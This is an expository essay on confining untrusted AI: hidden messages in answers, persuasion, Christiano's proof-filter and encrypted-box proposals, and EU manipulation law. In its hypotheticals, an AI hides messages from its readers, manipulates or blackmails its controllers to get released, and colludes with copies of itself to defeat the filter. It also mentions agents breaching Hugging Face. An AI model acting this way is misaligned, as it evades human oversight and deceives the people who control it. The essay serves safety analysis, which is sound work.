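# Hidden messages in AI answers and the other defences against AI persuasion

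## What a hidden message in an AI answer would be

A confined AI, which writers on AI safety also call a boxed AI or an oracle, can affect the world only through the answers it gives. It has no internet connection and controls no physical equipment. A person types a question and gets text back. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) describes an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". Confinement might let a developer get some use out of a powerful system it does not trust. Most AI products of 2026 are far from confined, since they run code and browse the web, but developers do isolate some systems. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the company began strengthening the network controls that separate its riskier workloads from the internet, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI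 Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

Isolating an AI's computer doesn't stop its answers from influencing the people who read them. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume that the developer can box the AI perfectly, and find that its answers could still be dangerous. A clever enough system could trick its controllers into giving it more control, bribe or blackmail them, or give answers whose side effects eventually lead to its release. They acknowledge that nobody knows how easily answers can manipulate people, so they assume the worst case, an arbitrarily intelligent AI with at least one possible output that would set it free, reasoning that a design that is safe in this case is also safe in easier ones. This is a sensible way to test a design, but it helps less in deciding which kind of answer deserves the most worry, because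 it doesn't specify what the dangerous output would look like.

People who take the problem seriously disagree about what a hidden message would be. Some fear content that the reader cannot see, and want to take away every choice the AI has in how it answers. Paul Christiano's *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010) is an early proposal of this kind, and in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010) Christiano compared such a system to a hostile genie that can speak only through a filter. Others think people are persuaded by what they can read, and would rather limit the form of answers, have other people check them, and train readers. Weighing these views requires a threat model for each kind of harmful answer, which states who the attacker is, what it can do, whom it wants to reach and what harm would follow.

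### One question, three routes to harm

Suppose a home cook asks a hostile AI, "What can I use in place of table salt?" A decent answer would be a paragraph suggesting lemon juice, vinegar, herbs and perhaps a potassium-based substitute, with a caution for people with kidney disease.

An AI could give a cook sound advice about lemon juice and use the exact wording to carry a hidden message, meaning content that an ordinary reader cannot see and that has to be decoded to be understood. This is possible only if the AI has some choice of wording. For the message to do harm, the cook has to pass the answer on, and it has to reach a decoder, the person or program that extracts the message. The decoder has to know that there is something to extract, and then has to act on it. Rewording the text on the way will often destroy the message, although some concealment schemes survive a paraphrase.

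The AI could also try to change the cook's mind. It might argue outright that medical warnings about salt are a fraud and that the cook should stop taking blood-pressure tablets. This is overt persuasion, since anyone can see what the text is for. Or it might answer the question helpfully while nudging the cook to bring every future health question to the AI and none to a doctor. This is covert persuasion, which is readable text meant to change the reader's mind without revealing that aim. It is easy to confuse with a concealed message because both keep something from the reader, but covert persuasion hides only its purpose, not any of its words. Persuasion needs no accomplice, but the cook has to read the text, believe it and act on it. A sceptical cook would stop it, and so might a second person who reads the answer first, or a rule that allows only a list of ingredients.

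The remaining route is a plan or design with a flaw in it, and the salt question has a real precedent. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, from August 2025, describes a 60-year-old man who replaced table salt with sodium bromide bought online. After three months he arrived at an emergency department with paranoia and hallucinations. Nobody suggests malice, and BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity* adds that the doctors could not verify what ChatGPT had told him. The case is therefore weak evidence about ChatGPT, but it does show that a wrong answer to an ordinary question can put a reader who follows it in hospital.

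A hostile AI could do the same thing on purpose. It would only need the people carrying out the plan to believe that its answer is competent, which they more or less assumed when they asked. A check by someone knowledgeable before anyone acts would stop it. A pharmacist, for example, would catch sodium bromide at once. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Stuart Armstrong (2013) worries about a harder case, in which brilliant new technology contains "undetectable" poison pills. Checking does not help if the best available checkers cannot find the flaw. Whether they can find it probably depends a great deal on whether the question was about dinner or a new type of reactor.

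### The prisoners' problem and the confinement problem

Steganography is hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one so that an observer does not know it is there. Anderson and Petitcolas (1998), in *On The Limits of Steganography*, distinguish it from cryptography, which conceals a message's content but not its existence. An answer about salt that ended in a block of ciphertext would make a reader suspicious. Steganography is ancient. Herodotus describes how the Greeks learned of Xerxes' hostile intentions from a message hidden under the wax of a writing tablet.

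In 1983 the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons posed the prisoners' problem, now the standard puzzle about hidden messages. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. A warden carries every message between them and delivers only those he can read and finds harmless, so they must hide the plan in messages that look innocent to him. As Anderson and Petitcolas explain, the story was partly a ruse to get academics to think about a classified problem in arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union planned to put sensors in each other's nuclear facilities. The sensors would report such things as the number of missiles without revealing their location, and each side had to be sure that the other's equipment was not secretly sending more.

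*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes the smallest possible case, a code in which two different ciphertexts decrypt to the same message. An inspector with the decryption key opens either one, finds the message he expected, and correctly concludes that nothing is hidden in it. But the sender chose which ciphertext to send, and that choice gives one extra bit of information to a partner who can tell the two apart. Simmons also showed that some digital signature schemes allow the covert channel to carry as much information as the open one.

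For a confined AI, the AI and the decoder are the prisoners and the person reading the answer is the warden. Anderson and Petitcolas make the usual assumption that the warden knows the method, so the prisoners' safety depends entirely on a secret key they share. Two accomplices could have agreed on a key before their arrest, but a confined AI has no obvious opportunity to agree on anything with anyone outside. This difference is part of what makes the comparison useful.

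The warden can alter messages as well as read them. Anderson and Petitcolas retell the story of a postal censor who changed "father is dead" in a telegram to "father is deceased". The recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?" The change kept the telegram's ordinary meaning, so the reply exposed a correspondent to whom the choice of word mattered.

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) described a closely related problem a decade before Simmons. A customer runs a program written by somebody else and gives it confidential data. The program can harm the customer by doing its job badly or by leaking the data to the program's owner. Bad work produces wrong outputs that the customer can complain about, but a leak generally leaves no evidence.

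Lampson then lists ways to leak. The program might store the data until its owner calls, write it to a file the owner can open, or slow the machine down in a pattern that another program can observe. The most instructive leak is the bill. Nobody can simply cut that channel, because the owner has every right to see what the customer owes. If the program may charge any amount from $10.00 to $20.23, it has 1,024 possible amounts, and the owner can learn from the exact amount which of 1,024 things is true of the customer's data. Lampson estimated that restricting the form of bills would reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and that eliminating it would take something more drastic.

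Under a rule Lampson calls masking, the caller, and never the confined program, determines what goes into any channel that others can observe. The bill, for example, works like a purchase order: the customer calculates the price in advance from published terms, and the program can only accept or refuse the job. Enforcing the rule on every channel may take a lot of resources, so Lampson mentions a less demanding alternative for customers who can accept some leakage, which is to limit the amount.

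In *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy applies Lampson's scheme to AI. An AI that could signal in Morse code through its computer's cooling fan would have a covert channel, one that the designers never meant to carry information. A text terminal is a legitimate channel, like the bill. Better isolation therefore does not stop a message hidden in an answer, because the answer leaves through a channel that is meant to be open. An important difference from the 1973 case is that Lampson's program has an owner who is waiting for the bill and knows how to read it, while for a confined AI someone has to explain who that recipient would be.

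### How much an answer can conceal

Suppose that the questioner would be equally content with any of *N* different answers. An AI that is free to pick among them can make its pick stand for something. The capacity of the answer is the number of bits it can carry through choices that the questioner did not fix:

*C* = log₂ *N*

If only one answer is acceptable, the capacity is log₂ 1 = 0. Two acceptable answers give one bit, as with Simmons's pair of ciphertexts. Now take a paragraph about salt with 20 places where any of 4 wordings would do, and assume that a choice in one place does not restrict the others. The number of possible paragraphs is

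*N* = 4²⁰ = 2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 trillion

and the capacity is 40 bits, or 2 bits per place. All trillion paragraphs give the same advice, and a reader who sees one of them has no way of knowing that it was this one for a reason.

Forty bits hold only five characters of ordinary computer text, enough for the word "bread". But they could be very useful to a decoder who already has a list of a trillion options and needs to know which one to take. A single bit is enough to give the go-ahead to someone who is waiting for it.

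The formula gives an upper limit for sound answers, since wordings that clash with each other reduce the count. An AI willing to give bad answers has more to choose from, so Armstrong and O'Rourke count every permitted output, right or wrong. By that count, a question with 1,024 possible answers allows 10 bits. The difference between sound and bad answers matters because of Lampson's point about evidence. Someone may eventually notice a wrong answer, but nobody has reason to complain about a well-chosen synonym.

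The obvious defence is to shrink *N*, which Armstrong considered in a 2013 paper. An AI that can reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined" can send about 1.6 bits per answer. Letting it state a probability to three significant figures raises that to roughly 10 bits. Armstrong adds that such limits do not prevent the AI from manipulating people through the plain meaning of its answers.

An openly persuasive paragraph needs none of this capacity. If the paragraph telling the cook to give up blood-pressure tablets had its wording fixed in all 20 places, the AI would have no spare choices and the capacity would fall to zero, but the full argument against the tablets would remain. If an editor instead reworded all 20 places, the argument would still remain, though a hidden message would probably be lost. Removing the persuasion requires restricting what the paragraph may recommend, which is a different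 and usually greater loss. The calculation also doesn't cover the sodium bromide answer, because a dangerous ingredient was never one of the acceptable wordings.

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction when they define steganography in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*. They observe that people and programs hide messages to achieve something, so a hidden message must eventually affect what its receiver does. They compare how much a text helps a receiver who can decode it with how much it helps an equally capable agent who cannot, and call the difference the steganographic gap. If a text raises the receiver's accuracy on a task by 30 percentage points and the other agent's by 5, the gap is 25 points. The gap for the paragraph against the tablets would be zero, because there is nothing in it to decode.

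### The popular version of the worry

In *Oracle AGI*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, RationalSieve (2022) imagined a possibly hostile AI on a perfectly isolated computer, exchanging text with a few selected people. The AI might give one of them a message for the public that looks helpful but secretly contains instructions for building nanobots, a bioweapon or an antimatter reactor.

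The scenario does show a gap in the usual way of thinking about confinement. LessWrong's reference page *AI Boxing (Containment)* names two challenges, keeping the AI from interacting with the world and keeping it from convincing someone to let it out. In RationalSieve's story, the hardware contains the AI and nobody agrees to let it out, but a decoder anywhere on Earth could pick up the published text.

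The question leaves out the decoder. Somebody would have to suspect that a helpful public notice contained a bioweapon recipe, know how to extract it, and be willing to build the weapon. The decoder would probably be another AI system, and Anwar and colleagues see early signs of steganographic ability in current language models. Sending the recipe would also take many answers. A 500-word page has about 3,000 characters, and even if the AI compressed it to one bit per character, which is close to the best that English allows, it would need 75 answers carrying 40 bits each. Fewer would be needed if the answers were longer and allowed more variation.

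One reply on the forum described two other routes. The AI could supply the schematic for a useful machine that in reality does something for the AI's benefit. Or, if it talked with the same few people for long enough, it could work out their personality flaws and exploit them. Either route would need only the people already reading its answers.

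## The view that an untrusted AI must have no choice in how it answers

If a confined AI supplies a proof of a theorem, and a program that checks every line finds no mistake, then the theorem is true whatever the AI's motives. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano argues that the proof may still be dangerous. Any provable theorem has a great many proofs that the checker would accept, because a writer can reorder the steps, rename the variables or add a detour. A hostile AI could search these proofs for one that also harms its reader. Christiano imagines a proof that carries an encoded threat and tricks people into giving the AI more influence, and a program that correctly predicts the motion of galaxies but is also a destructive AI.

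A stricter check would not help, because nothing in the proof is wrong. The LessWrong user jimrandomh, who defended the post in its comments, described the danger as correct information with "all of its degrees of freedom besides correctness" turned against the reader. If a million valid proofs would satisfy the questioner, the AI can still hide about 20 bits of information in its choice of proof.

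The best argument for treating this as the central problem is that the defender needs to know very little about the attack. Someone who tries to block threats, bribes and coded instructions one at a time has to recognise each of them, and the AI may be much cleverer than that person. Someone who takes away the AI's choice between correct answers doesn't have to guess how it would have used that choice, or who the decoder might be. This would even stop any covert persuasion that depends on picking one correct answer over another. Christiano never explains how a reader would come to understand an encoded threat. That makes it harder to judge how likely the attack is, but it matters less for the defence, which is meant to work against tricks nobody has thought of.

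### A filter that releases one bit

Christiano's protocol places a filter, a small proof-checking program, between the AI and the questioner. The AI gives its proof to the filter, and nobody else sees it. The filter outputs "yes" if the proof is valid and meets the questioner's conditions, and "no" if it doesn't. The AI can therefore cause only two outcomes, and a person can think through both beforehand. An AI that could answer early or late could also signal through its timing, much like Lampson's program that slows its machine down. To prevent this, the filter accepts proofs for a fixed period, say ten minutes, and always outputs its answer at the end of it.

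The AI also needs a reason to try. Christiano assumes that it cares about something more than it cares about harming people, and that the questioner controls this. His simplest example is an AI that wants its reward button to be pressed before its punishment button. The questioner presses the reward button if the answer is "yes" and the punishment button if it is "no". Either way, the questioner then destroys the AI and starts a fresh one for the next question.

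An AI cannot get a "yes" by lying, because the filter outputs "yes" only if it receives a valid proof. It can get a false "no" by withholding a proof, but it is then punished. Some AIs will be punished even though they withheld nothing, because the proof they were asked for does not exist. When a commenter worried that these AIs might refuse to cooperate, Christiano replied that refusing would have no effect, because nothing they could send would change the filter's output.

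Single bits are enough to extract a whole proof. The questioner first asks for a proof of length 1, then of length 2, and so on until the filter outputs "yes", and then works out the proof digit by digit. For a small example, let proofs be strings of 0s and 1s, and suppose that the shortest valid ones the AIs can find are 0110, 0111, 1010 and 1101. Suppose too that 1101 is the one that would harm its reader. An AI that answered directly would hand over 1101. Under the protocol, the questioner puts each of these questions to a different AI:

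| Can you find a valid proof... | Filter's output | What the questioner learns |
|---|---|---|
| of length 1? | no | |
| of length 2? | no | |
| of length 3? | no | |
| of length 4? | yes | The proof has four digits |
| of length 4 that begins with 0? | yes | It begins 0 |
| of length 4 that begins with 00? | no | It begins 01 |
| of length 4 that begins with 010? | no | It begins 011 |
| of length 4 that reads 0110? | yes | It is 0110 |

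Eight questions yield four digits, at two questions per digit. The result is the shortest proof that the AIs could find. If they could find several of that length, it is the one that comes first when 0 is sorted before 1. Christiano wrote that the AIs had "exactly zero influence" over which proof came out, though he admitted that this was hard to state formally.

The protocol prevents an AI from choosing the worst valid answer, but it doesn't help when typical valid answers are bad. Christiano's example is that almost all cures for cancer might also wipe out humanity.

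Some commenters doubted the filter itself. RolfAndreassen asked how it could recognise a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was then open, and yet be immune to manipulation by something much smarter than its designer. But checking a proof is far easier than finding one, since the checker only has to confirm that each line follows from earlier lines. Another commenter, jsteinhardt, estimated that very good software contains about one error per 10,000 lines, and thought a proof checker would need far fewer lines than that. The filter is probably the most reliable part of the design.

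### From two trillion questions to eighty

A proof of a trillion digits would take two trillion questions, at two per digit. Asking them one after another, at ten minutes each, would take about 38 million years. Christiano therefore describes a faster variant that needs about 80 questions, or a little over 13 hours.

The first way to find the shortest length with fewer questions is to halve the range instead of trying every length in turn. The questioner asks for a proof of at most half a trillion digits, then keeps halving whatever range remains. Forty questions are enough, because 2⁴⁰ is slightly more than a trillion.

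The questioner now knows how long the proof is but not what it contains, and there may be any number *N* of valid proofs of that length. The next step adds random constraints, each of which about half of all possible proofs satisfy. A constraint might require, for example, an even number of 1s in a randomly chosen set of positions. After *k* constraints, the expected number of surviving proofs is

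*N* / 2ᵏ

If *N* is 1,024, ten constraints leave about one proof. The questioner doesn't know *N*, but can use the same halving method to search for the right number of constraints, asking each time whether an AI can find a proof that satisfies the first *k*. This search takes about 40 more questions.

For the last question, the filter releases an entire proof instead of one bit. This is safe only if the AI can think of exactly one proof that will pass the filter. If the questioner stopped ten constraints too early, the AI could pick the worst of about a thousand proofs. Christiano said that a careful version makes the chance of such an error negligible. The released proof is now random instead of the alphabetically first, which should be just as good, since the AI still did not choose it.

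### Whether separate copies can coordinate

The protocol relies on each AI acting for itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI safety writer who founded LessWrong, objected that the AIs could cooperate without exchanging messages. Each could work out that the others were in the same position and predict what they would do. Yudkowsky had developed timeless decision theory, a theory of rational choice in which an agent takes into account that others who reason the same way will reach the same decision.

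In the same comments, jsteinhardt described a plan the AIs might settle on, in which they aim for the alphabetically first proof that contains a harmful message and withhold every proof that lacks one. In the example above, that proof is 1101. The AI asked for a proof beginning with 0 could supply 0110, but sends nothing. The questioner concludes that the proof begins with 1 and asks for one beginning with 10. The next AI could supply 1010, but also sends nothing. These two AIs accept punishment for sending nothing, and the remaining two answer honestly. After the usual eight questions, the questioner holds 1101 and has no sign that anything went wrong.

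Christiano's defence was that no AI of the right kind would accept it. He said the scheme did not depend on keeping the AIs apart, so he could let them communicate freely. An AI that held back a proof would suffer its worst possible outcome, and nothing the others did later could make up for that. As jimrandomh pointed out, this differs from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do better if both cooperate than if both betray each other. Here every AI does better if all of them answer honestly than if all of them hold back their proofs.

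That depends on what the AIs want. A commenter called nshepperd imagined AIs that value paperclips, staples and buckets. They could all refuse to give any proof except one that leads someone to release a new AI, which would then make some of each. An AI would join in if it valued its share of that future more than it disliked the punishment. Christiano agreed that this would defeat the scheme. He needed AIs that valued human generosity now above "world domination later", such as one that cares only about which button somebody presses first, or one that wants its first paperclip as soon as possible.

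He thought that specifying a goal like this would be much easier than specifying human values. Yudkowsky answered that anyone who could give an AI a stable goal was working on a different problem from boxing. Vladimir Nesov, another regular on the forum, asked why a questioner with such a well-motivated AI wouldn't just ask it in plain English. Christiano replied that rewarding honesty in plain English requires being able to recognise a lie, while the filter only has to check for a proof. This answers Nesov well, but it does not show that anyone could build an AI with the required goal.

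Christiano later added a note to the post accepting that the argument had a flaw. It needed a theorem of the form "a rational agent will do X", which nobody knew how to prove. For instance, an AI that wanted the reward might still turn it down if it suspected that it was in a simulation and that the real reward depended on its simulated copy refusing.

The withdrawal followed a comment from Wei Dai in April 2012 that pointed to a puzzle about bargaining. In *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (Dai, 2012), one AI wants paperclips, another wants staples, and the millionth digit of pi determines which of them controls the universe. The AI in control can use the universe to make either 10¹⁰ of what it wants or 10²⁰ of what the other wants. Before either has calculated the digit, both would gain from agreeing that the winner will hand over control, since a 50% chance of 10²⁰ is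 far better than a 50% chance of 10¹⁰. Once they know the digit, the loser can ask the winner to honour the deal it would have made beforehand.

Dai suggested that Christiano's AIs might be in a similar position. Before an AI has searched for a proof, it doesn't know whether it will benefit from cooperation or have to sacrifice itself, so it might commit in advance to cooperating. Christiano replied, "This scheme doesn't work", and added that his earlier post on boxing had held up surprisingly well.

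Christiano was right to withdraw the protocol, even though Dai's puzzle doesn't prove that the AIs would conspire. Dai left open whether the winner ought to honour the deal, and Nesov, after arguing for keeping control, ended up unsure. The protocol was supposed to guarantee safety from an AI far cleverer than its users, and it can't do that while people disagree about how such an AI would reason.

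Part of the idea still works for problems with only one correct answer, which jsteinhardt had suggested using to avoid the coordination problem. A large number has one set of prime factors, and if the questioner requires them in increasing order, there is only one way to write them. The AIs then have no alternative answer to coordinate on. They can still refuse to answer, which makes them useless, but the choice between answering and refusing gives them only a single bit of influence.

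### Running the AI under encryption

A filter controls what the AI puts in its answer, but not the heat and radio waves given off by the computer it runs on. In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Christiano noted how hard it is to say what a superintelligence could do with these. His solution was fully homomorphic encryption, a method of computing on encrypted data without decrypting it. Craig Gentry had recently shown that this was possible if a certain problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points, is as hard to solve as it seems.

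The operator encrypts the AI's program and gives it to a computer that doesn't have the secret key. The computer runs the program in encrypted form and produces an encrypted answer. The checker tests that answer while it is still encrypted, and the operator decrypts a single bit that shows whether it passed. Nobody decrypts the answer itself unless it passed.

According to Christiano, the encrypted AI has no effect on the rest of the world while it runs that any feasible computation could detect. If it did, an observer could use that effect to tell an encrypted hostile AI from an encrypted harmless program, which the encryption is designed to prevent. The observer learns little more than the program's length. When a later commenter suggested that an AI might pause and resume in a pattern like Morse code, Christiano replied that nobody could give an encrypted program the ability to pause.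 The computer performs the same operations whatever the AI is thinking, so the AI could not send a message through the cooling fan in Yampolskiy's example.

The guarantee holds only if the lattice problem is in fact hard and the operator keeps the secret key, and any computer that uses it, out of the AI's reach. It also ends when somebody decrypts the answer. Christiano acknowledged that if a problem has several solutions, the AI can influence people by its choice of solution. Encryption stops leaks through the hardware but not messages in the released text, so he also needed the filter protocol, which he withdrew. He has since commented that he thinks the cryptography is fine but no longer endorses the idea or finds it interesting.

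### The cost of the encrypted box

Running a program under encryption is slow because the computer must hide which data the program is using. An ordinary program that needs one item from memory goes straight to it. Under encryption this would reveal which item the program was using, so the computer has to process every item each time. A commenter on the 2010 post calculated that a program with 500 megabytes of memory might run 500 million times slower. Christiano answered that other styles of programming avoid much of this slowdown. He optimistically guessed that with the cryptography of the day and dedicated hardware, programs would run a couple of billion times slower, and he thought a determined effort might eventually reduce this to 100 times.

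More recently, critics of the idea put the slowdown at 1,000 to 1,000,000 times. An hour of computing would take about six weeks at the lower figure and 114 years at the higher. They add that faster chips cannot remove all of the slowdown, because encryption multiplies the amount of data and the number of operations on any chip. A company that reduced the slowdown to ten times would still need ten times as much computing power to train an AI inside the box as its competitors would need outside it.

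Measurements from 2026 support the critics. *Updates on HEIR homomorphic encryption* (2026) reports that encryption slowed a very small fraud-detection network by a factor of 4,000, from half a millisecond to 2 seconds. *Cachemir* (2026) describes a system designed to speed up encrypted language models, which took 1.61 minutes per token (a word or piece of a word) to run Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024. At that rate, a 100-token answer about salt would take 2 hours and 41 minutes. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (2026) describes Themis, which took about six minutes to pass a 128-token input through the same model once on a single high-end AI chip, and was 4.5 times faster than an earlier system.

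The encrypted box would probably be slower than these figures suggest. Researchers built such systems to protect a customer's private data, and the customer holds the key. Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, explain that existing systems have to go back to the customer for every token they generate. In Christiano's box, nobody may decrypt any part of the answer before the checker has approved it. Kanpak and Unat's system is closer to this because it keeps the whole process encrypted until the answer is complete. Running GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with roughly a sixty-fifth as many parameters as Llama-3-8B, it took 77 minutes to process the prompt and then 544 seconds per token. The salt answer would take this system more than 16 hours and would be much worse than Llama-3-8B's.

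Special hardware may help. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully encrypted data without decrypting it*, Intel has demonstrated a chip that does encrypted arithmetic 1,074 to 5,547 times faster than a 24-core server processor. This speedup can't be compared directly with a 4,000-fold slowdown, because it is measured against an ordinary processor doing the same encrypted work. *Cachemir* had already made most of its basic operations 100 to 1,000 times faster by moving them to graphics chips, so the two gains don't multiply.

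The extra computation seems to rule out encrypting an everyday assistant. It is a weaker objection to encrypting an AI that answers one question a year, if the answer is worth waiting months for. But even then, the AI has to be trained. Christiano imagined someone arriving with the code of an AI that nobody had run, whereas developers today run a model an enormous number of times during training. If the hardware can leak, it can leak then too, and encrypting the training as well would bring back the full computational burden.

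### The 2026 proposal to split the AI between three computers

*A solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (Terrisse, 2026), posted on LessWrong in July, tries to avoid both the heavy computation that homomorphic encryption requires and its reliance on an unproven assumption. An earlier encryption scheme, proposed in *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* (Terrisse, 2023), required a quantum computer, and Terrisse later found that it leaked information about the program. The new post instead uses secure multi-party computation, which cryptographers invented in the 1980s. It splits the AI's program into three shares and gives each to a different computer. The computers run the program together, but no single share reveals anything about it.

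The method hides each number as the starting height of a random line. To hide 5, the owner might draw the line *y* = 5 + 2*x* and give the three computers its heights at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 7, 9 and 11. A computer that knows only one point cannot tell where the line starts, since lines with every possible starting height pass through that point. Two points would settle it. Now hide 3 with the line *y* = 3 + 4*x*, whose heights are 7, 11 and 15. If each computer adds its own two numbers, the results are 14, 20 and 26. These lie on the line *y* = 8 + 6*x*, which starts at 8, so the computers have added 5 and 3 without seeing either. (Real systems use a finite set of numbers, so that a single share gives away nothing at all.)

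Multiplication is harder because multiplying two lines gives a curve, and the computers have to exchange messages to turn it back into a line. Any calculation can be built from these additions and multiplications, so the three machines can run any program. The secrecy holds even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

Terrisse tested the method on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Each step took about a second, three times as long as without the protection. That is much better than a slowdown of thousands of times, but the test kept all three shares on one computer. A real box would need machines far enough apart that no stray signal could carry a share from one to another, and Terrisse recommends at least a kilometre. Every round of messages would then add a delay, which Terrisse reduces by sending many messages at once. Nobody has reported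 running a language model this way for confinement, so the test is weak evidence of how much the method would slow down an AI.

The proposal also assumes that the three computers follow the protocol and don't leak to one another. If any two pool their shares, the secrecy is lost, although a version with more computers could tolerate some leaks. Terrisse therefore replaces a mathematical assumption with assumptions about buildings and cables, which people can at least inspect. At the end, the owner combines the shares of the result and reads it. The post improves the half of Christiano's plan that was already stronger, but it offers no way to make the result safe to read.

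### Problems whose answers a machine can check

All of this applies only to questions for which someone can write a checker in advance, such as proving a theorem or factoring a number. Christiano suggested that some scientific questions would also qualify, since a program can test whether a short theory correctly predicts a large body of existing data. These problems are valuable, and the view is quite useful for them even without the withdrawn protocol.

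Christiano's first example did not clearly qualify. In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, the operator asks the hostile AI to design a friendly one, and the checker has to certify that the design is friendly. Yudkowsky thought people were very unlikely to learn how to verify a finished AI from a hostile superintelligence before they learned how to build a friendly AI directly. Christiano agreed that certification was probably incredibly difficult, and said his real subject was how to quarantine dangerous code.

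The question about table salt fails for a more ordinary reason, which is that a program could check only part of the answer. It could compare the ingredients with an approved list and reject sodium bromide, but it could not check whether the cook has kidney disease, whether lemon juice suits the dish, or whether the answer gives the right amount of warning. Someone would have to turn "good advice for this cook" into conditions that a machine can test, and a person who could do that would hardly need the AI. Designs that limit the AI to options people wrote beforehand, or that train it on answers nobody reads, can handle some everyday questions.

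Explanations are even harder to fit into the protocol, because a good explanation depends on choosing the order of the steps, the examples and the names of things to suit the reader, and the protocol removes those choices. The shortest valid proof, with ties broken alphabetically, would establish that a theorem is true, but a mathematician might still not understand why. One commenter proposed that the hostile AI write a textbook, with exercises, so that people could learn to build a friendly AI themselves. Christiano called the idea of letting a human read an unconstrained textbook from such an AI "clearly absurd", which follows from his position. Some people go further and hold that no text from such an AI is safe to read.

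## The view that work on hidden messages neglects open persuasion

Christiano's protocol takes away an AI's choice between correct proofs, but most people who put questions to an AI want advice, and advice can do harm through its plain meaning. A cook who reads that medical warnings about salt are a fraud, and stops taking blood-pressure tablets, has not needed a decoder. Someone who cares mainly about that cook could object to the whole effort against hidden messages, on the ground that it uses up resources that would do more good elsewhere. This is the crowding-out argument, and it has four premises:

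1. A message cannot persuade a person who is unable to decode it.
2. Readable argument does change people's minds.
3. Measures that remove concealed messages leave readable argument intact.
4. Attention, money and legal drafting are limited, so work on concealed messages comes at the expense of defences against readable persuasion.

If all four premises hold, people who want to protect readers should put less effort into defending against hidden messages and more into limits on the form of answers, human review and reader training. All four are empirical, and later sections test the first three against experiments.

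Those three look plausible, with two qualifications. A message the cook cannot decode may still harm the cook if someone else decodes it and acts on it. Some measures against hidden messages also restrict argument. For example, a rule that allows only a list of ingredients would remove the argument against the tablets along with most of the room for a hidden message.

### What displacement would look like

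Attention and money are limited, but work on hidden messages takes them from work on open persuasion only if they would otherwise have gone there. Suppose a company moves two of its ten safety researchers to steganography. Persuasion work loses two people if they would otherwise have tested ways to protect readers, but none if they would otherwise have improved the company's encryption. Counting how many people now work on each subject therefore cannot show whether one has drawn people from the other.

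A direct test would compare a funder's budgets or staff lists from before and after it took up steganography, preferably alongside those of a similar funder that did not. Laws and company policies are cruder evidence, but they are public and mostly dated, so anyone can see when drafters added or removed provisions on persuasion, and whether they did the opposite with provisions on concealment.

### From subliminal techniques to manipulation in EU law

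The European Union's AI Act bans a few AI practices, including some kinds of manipulation under Article 5(1)(a). The European Commission's first draft, from April 2021, banned AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" to distort somebody's behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm. Subliminal techniques use sights, sounds or touches that are too brief or subtle for a person to notice. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* gives the example of images or text flashed during a video too briefly for the viewer to be aware of them.

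Scholars objected that this wording was too narrow to capture the AI manipulation that worried people. A chatbot can exploit a lonely person's trust without flashing hidden images on a screen. Some critics wanted to keep the word "subliminal" but define it broadly, while others complained that the article was unclear and gave people too little protection. The draft did cover more than imperceptible stimuli, since a neighbouring clause dealt with systems that exploit vulnerable groups. Partly in response to the criticism, the European Parliament voted in June 2023 to extend the ban to "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".

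The extension survived into the final text, which Inside Privacy, a legal blog, quotes as covering techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban therefore applies even where nobody intended to manipulate anyone. This helps in cases involving AI, because a regulator doesn't have to attribute an intention to a model. The European Commission's later guidelines treat subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques together under the heading of harmful manipulation. A version of the Act's preamble in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, drafted before the guidelines, similarly lists stimuli that people cannot perceive "or other manipulative or deceptive techniques", which makes imperceptible stimuli one form of manipulation among several.

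The ban is still fairly narrow, because several conditions must hold at once. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists them. Somebody must sell, supply or use the AI system, and the system must use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

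Under these conditions, an answer to the cook's question that hides a message for an outside decoder in its choice of synonyms would probably fall outside the ban, because it doesn't change what the cook does. A helpful answer that quietly steers the cook away from doctors could be banned if the resulting harm were serious enough. So could the false claim that warnings about salt are a fraud, because it is a deceptive technique. But an open and honest argument for a bad decision would probably be legal. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the ban's target as AI that subtly manipulates people without their noticing, which fits covert persuasion much better than overt persuasion.

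The drafters began with influences that people cannot perceive, and Parliament did not vote to add perceptible ones until after two years of criticism. This seems to support the crowding-out argument, but the drafters probably did not get the word "subliminal" from research on hidden messages in AI answers. European media law already banned subliminal advertising, as the European Audiovisual Observatory points out, and legislators commonly base new prohibitions on familiar ones.

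A subliminal image also differs from a concealed message. The flashed image is supposed to affect the person watching directly, without a decoder. If it does, it counts against the premise that people are safe from messages they cannot read. A message hidden in the choice of synonyms has no effect on the cook. Lawyers who spent time on the meaning of "subliminal" were therefore not working on steganography.

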